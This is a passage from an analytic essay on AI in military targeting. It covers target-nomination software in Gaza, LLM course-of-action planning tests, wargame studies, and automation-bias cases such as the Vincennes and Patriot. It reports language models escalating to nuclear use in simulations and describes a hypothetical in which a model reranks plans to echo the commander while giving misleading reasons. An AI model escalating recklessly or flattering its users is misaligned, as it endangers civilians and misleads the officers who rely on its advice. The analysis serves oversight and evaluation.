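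It is reasonable to conclude that the army used software to nominate people and buildings on a very large scale, and that some officers checked some names very briefly. The number of people who died because of a wrong score is less certain. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that, in general, people without privileged access can rarely establish what part such a system played in a particular strike. Whether a score could ever justify treating a person as a lawful target is a separate question. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that finds that Lavender violates the law of war.

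### From a name to a house

Where's Daddy added the inference that the person on the list was now at home. According to Abraham, the army usually attacked these people at night in their family houses because they were easier to find there. Balmer (2026) reports in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that officers described data from thousands of hacked phones and said that the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike.

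Those words are fairly good evidence that a father has come home, but no evidence that he is a fighter, and he may leave before the bomb arrives. The film's directors say that in many cases the target was not there. In the invented example, 74% of the names on the list are fighters. If the person is still at home in 90% of strikes, a fighter will be there in only about 66% of them, while the family will be there much more often.

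### Why errors fall on particular groups

A false-positive rate is an average, and some people are much more likely than others to be wrongly identified as targets. Bruun and Bo give the example of software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers commonly use them. The card is a proxy, a feature that stands in for something the software cannot observe.

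Suppose 40,000 of the 970,000 civilians in the example are migrant workers, and the software wrongly flags 10% of them, or 4,000 people. If it flags 5,700 of the other 930,000 civilians, the overall false-positive rate is still 1%. But migrant workers, who are 4% of the civilians, account for 41% of the false positives. A test that reported only the overall rate would not show this difference.

Contacts cause the same kind of problem. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) warns that software might link people to an enemy because they attended the same school or have a mutual acquaintance. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers and civil defence workers because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. It also flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an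 operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Most of these errors affect people who live or work near fighters, which many civilians cannot avoid.

War can also change what a feature indicates. Moving house often might be unusual in peacetime, but after an evacuation order most of a city's residents do it. A classifier trained before the war would then give displaced families higher scores unless its developers retrained it or removed the feature.

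Some errors begin with the training data. Fortune reports that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers among the Hamas operatives. A classifier trained on such examples learns to flag similar people, and its developers may count the results as successes. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that in 2021 Gospel's training data did not include objects that analysts had examined and rejected as targets. Software trained on such data can learn what targets have in common, but it has little chance to learn how a weapons store differs from an ordinary warehouse. The army may have corrected this since.

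Unrepresentative data can also cause estimates to miss civilians. Bruun and Bo note that software that counts civilians near a target may not detect people in wheelchairs if its training pictures include few of them. The Jerusalem Post reports that analysts estimated the number of people in an area of Gaza partly from drone footage and from phones connecting to mobile masts. Small children have no phones, and phones run down when the electricity fails. An estimate that does not allow for this will be too low, so a strike may seem to endanger fewer people than it does.

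Developers can look for these errors by measuring false positives separately for each group, such as migrant workers, displaced people or relatives of known fighters. Deleting a proxy may not be enough, because other features can carry the same information. A program that ignores prepaid cards may still pick out migrant workers by their addresses and foreign calls. More representative data would help, but Bruun and Bo point out that this requires gathering more information about the local population. An army might have to put far more civilians under surveillance to make fewer mistakes about them, and it could later use the same records to find targets.

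## Planning with language models

Once a commander has a list of targets, staff must still work out which to attack first, with which forces, and whether attacking them would achieve the aim. They do this by writing several courses of action and comparing them. Language models can now draft such plans in seconds, but judging the drafts is harder because a fluent, orderly plan can rest on assumptions that nobody has confirmed.

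### From a commander's intent to a ranked list

In American joint doctrine, the staff begin with mission analysis, in which they read everything they have received and define the problem. They then develop several courses of action, test each against the enemy's likely responses, compare the results and recommend one. The commander accepts the recommendation, changes it or asks for something else. Among other things, each course of action should be feasible with the available forces and clearly different from the others, so the commander has a real choice.

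Suppose the commander who wanted to reduce enemy shelling within two weeks also wants the railway working again within a month. A planner gives a language model this intent, along with intelligence reports, a list of available forces and the rules of engagement. The model first sorts the material into tasks, limits, facts and assumptions. It has to infer one necessary task, finding out how shells reach the guns, because the commander's order doesn't mention it.

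The model then drafts three plans: bomb the warehouse, damage the railway line outside the town, or attack the lorries that carry shells to the guns at night. When the planner asks how the enemy would respond, the model lists countermeasures, such as unloading the trains further back. Finally it compares the plans for speed, risk to the force and harm to civilians, and within minutes the planner has a ranked list. The railway is first, because a bomb on open track endangers nobody in the flats, followed by the lorries and then the warehouse.

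Existing systems already do parts of this. COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich described in 2024, accepts a mission as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). Maven's language models can also draft courses of action. Testing plans against an enemy is at an earlier stage. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes AI wargaming platforms for this step as proposals. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) presents an experimental method that keeps the friendly plan fixed, generates eight enemy responses and picks the response with the highest quality score.

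### How well models define the problem

The most detailed evidence on mission analysis comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026). The test gave twenty language models the planning documents for ten invented crises and asked for a brief of up to 3,000 words. The documents included unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that planning experts had written. On a sample of items, its grades matched the majority view of four human planners 78% of the time.

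The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when the answer combined several facts, and 33% when the model had to infer it. The briefs scored lowest (31%) on identifying what the commander still needed to find out. Six in ten failures were omissions. For example, one brief on a crisis over Cuba listed the regime's weaknesses and called for publishing evidence of killings, but did not explain how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

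The study has no human baseline, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one such brief. The results therefore do not show whether 62% is better or worse than a real staff would manage. The pattern of mistakes is still useful, since staff build every later plan on this first step. Giving the models more computing effort for reasoning did not reliably help.

### The DASH experiments

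The US Air Force has tested the next step, producing the plans, in a series of two-week events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers work beside battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The first event was in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

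DASH 2, held that summer, dealt with matching aircraft and weapons to a target. Developers watched crews do the job and built tools to help, and the Air Force then compared crews with and without the tools. DASH 3, held in September, set broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. In the published figures, the software did better on every measure.

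| Measure | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time to produce options | About 16 minutes | About 8 seconds |
| DASH 2: options produced | 3 | 10 |
| DASH 3: time to produce a plan | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3: share of plans judged workable | 48% | 97% (best tool only) |

The DASH 2 figures come from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, which quotes a Space Force general on the project. The general also said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". One kind of mistake was choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The Pentagon rated the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. It also said that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, though this is a forecast, not a test result.

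The department counted more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, each problem would have about 90 invalid plans, and no crew could read all 300 to find them.

The 97% from DASH 3 is for the best tool, while the 48% is for people in general. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or the average tool and the average crew. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data.

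The winning tool did well partly because its developers had cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing package and converted the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a war, someone would have to do this before planning began. The organisers also introduced weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it, so DASH 3 does not show that the tools had overcome the cloud problem from DASH 2.

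"Workable" is also a limited standard. Ohlund said the software considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. That list does not include civilians, so a plan might pass without anyone asking who lived near the target. It is also unclear from the published accounts how many of the tools used language models.

Even so, more than half the plans people produced under pressure were unworkable, and software that stores every missile's range could prevent some of those errors. One American participant called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

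AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported plans for three more sprints in 2026. In July a crew led by a member of the Space Force tried competing tools through a shared, government-owned interface, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement partway through. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the laboratory compared runs with and without the tools. This is the right test, but the article doesn't include times or the share of plans that were workable, so DASH 3 remains the main source of figures.

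### Language models in wargames

A plan can be workable but reckless, so researchers have tested whether language models favour escalation by putting them in charge of countries in simulated crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with details of the scenario.

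Concerns about escalation remain with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions.

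GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of them against other models, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. The highest action it typically took in a game also rose, from nuclear posturing to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases, a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme turned GPT-5.2's choices into all-out war.

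*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, put eight models in a role closer to an adviser's by asking them to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. It varied the details, repeated every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and using them in under 2%. Two of the five options were nuclear, so picking at random would have produced a nuclear recommendation in 40% of answers.

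More troubling, the models often answered the same escalation question inconsistently. All five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### Whether simulated play predicts real advice

Critics can fairly object that a model playing a president in a game may behave differently from one helping a military staff. The objection is stronger for Payne's game because its rules gave territory to the side that took the more forceful action, and enough territory won the game. Some of the escalation was therefore good play. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other features.

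The rules can't fully explain the results, because the models played differently under the same rules. In one scenario GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to strategic threats. But 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely, and Payne accepts that the scenarios are artificial.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that human players, like models, chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players for comparison. A real staff would give a model far more documents than it received in these studies, and would edit its output and reject some of it.

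The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would advise a real commander to escalate. The instability is more likely to carry over to real use, since real requests also contain deadlines and orders to win. An officer who asks once and gets a cautious plan may not know that repeating the request would have produced an aggressive one.

### False details and missing ones

Invented or overstated details in a plan are usually hard to distinguish from accurate ones. If an informant thought the lorries might be carrying shells, a draft could list the shells as a known fact. In the mission analysis test, models made the specific mistakes that experts had anticipated about a quarter of the time, and 44% of the time when listing known facts. A typical mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as true.

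Ohlund's team saw no invented details in DASH 3, where the tools worked from a prepared set of data. This suggests that a staff can partly prevent such errors by giving the model checked figures and using ordinary calculation for ranges and fuel. If the plan also links to the underlying records, a person can check the few facts that would make it fail if they were wrong.

Omissions need a different check, because there is no false sentence to find. One brief in the same test had "willing regional partners" in place of the names of seven partner governments. The phrase reads well, but a planner cannot learn from it whose airfields are available. Before they read the draft, staff can write a short list of what the plan must cover, because they may not notice what is missing if they read the draft first.

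### Plans that echo the commander

Language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is training on human ratings, since people often prefer answers that support their own views. The planning and wargame studies described here did not measure sycophancy, so they cannot show how strongly it affects staff work.

If a planner tells a language model that the commander likes the idea of bombing a warehouse, the model may move that plan from third to first and give convincing reasons that may not be why the ranking changed. The commander then takes the result as independent support for the plan, even though the planner had included the commander's opinion in the prompt.

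A staff can test whether a model favours the commander's preferred plan by running the same request in separate sessions, naming a different favourite each time and once naming none. If the model keeps ranking the named favourite highest, its ranking is no use as advice. It is safer to give the model the commander's aim and limits but leave out the preferred method. This takes some care, because a commander's written guidance often mixes the method with the aim and limits. Human staffs have the same weakness, so they would also benefit from drafting their plans before they hear which one the commander prefers.

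### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to a request can greatly change a language model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the English request also told the model to do all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. When it told the model to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

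The set-up was extreme, since launching always guaranteed victory and the request never mentioned civilians. Each figure also comes from only 30 runs. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language, so consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. Still, an officer might easily add an instruction about which language to use for the analysis without expecting it to affect the recommendation.

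The effect of wording varies between models. In Jensen and colleagues' study, sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike clearly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing only the country the model was advising had a larger effect. The average rate was 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

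A single answer doesn't show how much a model's recommendations vary between runs or with small changes to the prompt. Staff can agree on a wording, run it several times, repeat it with changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and show the commander how often each plan ranked first. This takes little time, since each run lasts under a minute. But a few matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model ranks one plan first in 80% of runs, five runs will all favour that plan about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the staff will see no sign that the model sometimes ranks another plan first.

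### Several plans, one hidden assumption

The three plans for reducing the shelling have different targets and use different forces, but all of them assume that the guns will run short of shells within two weeks without resupply. If the crews have already stacked a month's supply beside the guns, every plan will miss the deadline, however well the force carries it out.

The commander may believe that two alternatives remain if the first plan fails. If each plan has a 70% chance of success and the plans fail for unrelated reasons, all three will fail about 3% of the time (0.3³). If they all fail for the same reason, all three will fail 30% of the time.

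Asking for more plans may just repeat the same mistake in different forms. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* measures how varied its candidate plans are, but a measure based on targets and forces could rate plans as varied even if they share a mistake. A second model does not provide a fully independent opinion either. When Jensen and colleagues asked eight models whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, at least 99% of each model's answers advised against it. That advice may have been right, but similar training could produce the same agreement.

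A more direct check is to list the assumptions each plan depends on and look for any that all the plans share. The planner can then ask for a plan that would work if that assumption were false, such as attacking the guns themselves. Staff should also decide what the commander still needs to find out, which is the part of mission analysis that the models did worst. Here they need to know how many shells are already at the gun positions, which a drone might be able to show before anyone ranks the plans.

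## Approving a recommendation under time pressure

After analysts have checked the data and planners have chosen a course of action, an officer still has to approve or refuse the strike. On a busy day the officer may face hundreds of recommendations, most of them sound, and has to find the few that are not. The officer can fail by accepting bad advice or by refusing good advice. Psychologists have studied both failures for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine, and investigators have examined two military disasters in which crews misjudged information from their equipment.

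### Relying on a machine too much or too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine. An officer makes an error of commission by, for example, approving a strike on a lorry that software has wrongly labelled a rocket launcher. An officer makes an error of omission by, for example, failing to notice a bus beside a real launcher because no warning appeared. Omissions are harder to prevent, since nothing on the screen prompts the officer to look.

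Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Suppose software correctly warns that families are sleeping in a building, but the officer instead believes an informant who says it is empty. The families may die because the officer distrusted the software, so scepticism isn't always safer.

Habit can make people approve things without thinking, even on a machine they know to be faulty. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation therapy machine that often stopped with an unhelpful error message. Operators had to press P to continue, and some did so dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted the machine several times while it was repeatedly overdosing a patient. Pressing "approve" in a targeting queue could become just as automatic if nearly every press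 is harmless.

### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used.

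The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. Early in the flight, a sailor's equipment picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the sailor had aimed the equipment at the airfield and it did not automatically follow the airliner. The signal never reappeared, but the sailor had announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and nobody else in the control room questioned the identification.

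When the airliner was less than 15 miles away, another sailor began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, although the sailor's own screen showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking a second readout directly in front of him, which also showed the climb. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Medical specialists suggested that the sailor, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously rejected information that did not fit that expectation.

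The official investigation into the Vincennes incident found that Aegis had tracked the aircraft accurately, but that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew therefore had no correct identification to reject, contrary to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's account that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. Writers often cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, and the crew did ignore accurate height data, but they had earlier accepted a stray signal too readily, which is closer to automation bias.

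Senior officers disagreed about how much the false height report mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true height. Both may have been partly right. A correct report would have removed one reason to fire, but the captain would still have had less than a minute to decide, without knowing what the aircraft was.

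The design of the displays made the error easier to miss. The captain's large screens could not show height in real time, so he relied on spoken reports. Crowe asked the Navy to examine adding a simple indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, on the night of 22–23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

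The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, apparently without its crew knowing. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the British inquiry also blamed the system's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training.

Commanders then ordered launchers onto standby so that officers could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, explains why this precaution failed. Radar interference created the false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired immediately. Its missile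 struck a US Navy F-18.

An approval step protects people only if the person approving knows exactly what will happen next. The officer had not chosen to fire, and the "second look" depended on remembering a setting on someone else's equipment at the most stressful moment of the day.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software and let it run largely automatically. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even software that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The US Army Research Laboratory reported that friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of Patriot's actual engagements.

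The crews were also badly prepared to notice a false alarm. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly against ballistic missiles, and their ability to track aircraft had declined, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Boredom made this worse. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works.

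In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on procurement, arguing that Patriot malfunctioned because its software contractors had too little contact with the soldiers who would use it, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented this. Ding traces the Vincennes disaster to similar choices during development. This explanation is fairly compatible with Hawley's, since poor software creates false alarms and poor training leaves crews unable to catch them. On Ding's account, though, the first priority would be bringing operators into the design early, while on Hawley's it would be longer training and keeping experienced people in the job.

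Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged at least eight of those engagements successful, so crews should not simply distrust the system. Hawley still supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people trying to approve every shot.

### The West Point experiment

Accidents show what can go wrong, but not how often people accept bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from nine countries who had attended university.

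Every participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and were told it came from an AI or a human analyst. Some descriptions said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and others said testing was still under way. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

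The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer for themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Based on the trial numbers, these appear to be shares of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The more useful comparison covers only trials with wrong advice. Cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

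The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. About half the advice was correct, so they would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. The researchers counted advice as followed only if someone changed an answer to match it. Cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, so many of them had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

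The adviser's supposed level of testing also influenced the cadets. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the description mentioned extensive testing and 4.6% when it didn't, with little difference between AI and human advisers. The description barely affected the civilians. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, and in 2003 Patriot crews also had an official assurance that they could trust their system.

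The cadets' education may explain the result, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so other differences could be responsible. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more enthusiastic about its benefits, yet they doubted that it was more accurate than people. West Point also selects its students, and these cadets received a small amount of course credit for taking part.

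The study has other limits when applied to a targeting cell. Cadets are not experienced officers, and 293 of the 529 invited did not complete the survey. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The study could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Nobody was tired or in danger, and the survey took about 12 minutes. The result is encouraging evidence about young people at the start of a military career, but it provides little evidence about how officers judge recommendations after approving hundreds of them in a long night.

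### What other experiments add

The civilians came from a larger survey of about 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, which included the United States, China, Russia and Japan. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge may give people confidence in AI before they have learned how it fails. These figures include changes for better and for worse, so they measure willingness to defer, not error. They still suggest that an hour's introduction to a new tool could make some officers rely on it too much.

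People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. An officer who finds a case difficult is therefore more likely to rely on the software, but whatever makes the case difficult, such as smoke or a hidden wing, may also make the software more likely to be wrong.

In a 2024 set of experiments, Holbrook and colleagues had people on a simulated drone mission recall whether a briefly shown picture belonged to an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They could not look at the picture again, whereas the West Point participants could see enough detail to check the easier aircraft. This suggests that people resist bad advice better when they can still see the evidence, though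 the experiments differed in many other ways.

Aviation research provides some of the missing evidence on omissions. In a 1999 flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students were more likely to miss it than students without the aid. Some students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions even though fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

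More recent tests in healthcare support the same conclusion. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that experts often struggled to recognise and recover from an AI's mistakes, and that poor advice could do much more harm than good advice did good. Nurses and pilots differ from targeting officers, but all of them have to notice rare errors in mostly correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore reduce mistakes while making each remaining one harder for a person to catch.

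### How many errors get through

Suppose staff receive 1,000 target nominations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 20% let 40 through. Both groups can truthfully say that a human approved every target, even though the second group let through four times as many wrong ones.

The approval rate alone would not reveal the problem. If the reviewers reject no correct nominations, the careful group approves 960 of the 1,000 and the careless group 990. A list with only 10 errors, all of them caught, would also produce a 99% approval rate, so a commander who sees that rate might conclude that the software is excellent. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to measure how many errors the reviewers miss.

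Strict reviewers can also reject correct nominations. If the careful group wrongly rejected 5% of the 950 correct ones, it would turn down about 48 real targets while stopping 40 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the targets. Delaying a strike on a warehouse for a day while someone checks it again usually does little harm, but refusing to engage a missile that is about to land on a city could lead to many deaths.

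### How much time each approval gets

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. One team approving 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each, without a break. Twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per target, but covering the full day in eight-hour shifts would take sixty teams.

An officer can read a summary and perhaps look at one image in 86 seconds. The four data checks that might have caught the error at Minab would take about half an hour per target, so even twenty teams would have almost no time left to consider anything else.

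This calculation assumes that all the work happens on the day of the attack, which is rarely true of a planned campaign. Staff can review a bridge or a headquarters months earlier, without time pressure. The calculation should count only the targets that still need a full review once the fighting starts.

| Targets needing full review in 24 hours | One team | Five teams | Twenty teams |
|---|---|---|---|
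| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 7 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 300 | 5 minutes | 24 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 100 | 14 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |

If staff have prepared 900 of the 1,000 targets in advance, one team has about five minutes for each of the other 100, instead of 86 seconds. This allows for a last check of the prepared targets for changes, which would take 15 hours at one minute each. Without those checks, the team would have 14 minutes for each new target.

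Preparing targets in advance helps only if the earlier review was sound and its findings are still true. The school in Minab was on a prepared list, and an officer who trusted that preparation had little reason to spend longer on it. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the number of strikes whether approval was hasty, and would need to know when staff last reviewed each target, what they looked at and how long they spent.

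### Which remedies work

Some experimental evidence supports asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or request it. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they liked the designs less. The West Point experiment cannot confirm the effect, because everyone in it answered before seeing the advice. On the Vincennes, the air defence officer would have needed only a few seconds to follow a rule requiring him to read the aircraft's height before repeating a report.

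This remedy is harder to apply to a target nomination. An analyst who opens a nomination already knows that the software has flagged the site, even if the screen hides the label. A fairer test would have the analyst classify a mix of nominated and ordinary sites. That takes time away from real cases, so a unit might do it only for a sample.

Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, and planting known errors in the queue would address this. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures of luggage for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airport security staff already see false images of weapons for this reason. Planted errors can also be used to estimate how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 16 out of 20, their true catch rate is probably between 58% and 92%. Nobody appears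 to have published a trial of the method in a real targeting cell. The planted cases would need to resemble real mistakes, such as a barracks that has become a clinic, and the software must make it impossible to send one to a weapon.

Training can reduce automation bias, but probably not all of it. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that training did not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests when events departed from the script. Officers therefore need practice with unfamiliar failures, including cases where the screen shows no warning.

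Adding a second reviewer often improves safety less than expected. The same 2000 experiment found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice and to miss what the machine failed to flag. On the Vincennes, three other people supported the report that the airliner was descending, and investigators could not tell whether any of them had reached that view independently.

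If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and make unrelated mistakes, they let only 2 of the 50 wrong nominations through. If the second trusts the first, 10 get through. If halving the time each person has reduces their catch rate to 50%, two independent reviewers let about 12 through, more than one careful reviewer would. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first decision, have enough time, and preferably use a different source. The ICRC similarly recommends designs that let users check an output against another source of information.

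The case for limiting the number of approvals rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, four teams working around the clock can review 192 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 must add teams, prepare more targets in advance or accept less checking. A published limit would at least make that choice visible. If there is no limit, reviews can get shorter without anyone deciding that they should.

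Commanders can reasonably object that a daily limit could keep them from responding to an attack. Patriot crews could not have put off engaging an incoming missile because they had reached a limit, and troops under fire need help even if the review teams have used up their hours. The limit should therefore apply to targets that can wait, such as buildings, with a separate, faster procedure for immediate threats. Officers might be tempted to call every target urgent to avoid the limit, so someone outside the targeting cell should regularly check how often they use the faster procedure and whether those targets could have waited.

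## Judging advice whose reasons are hidden

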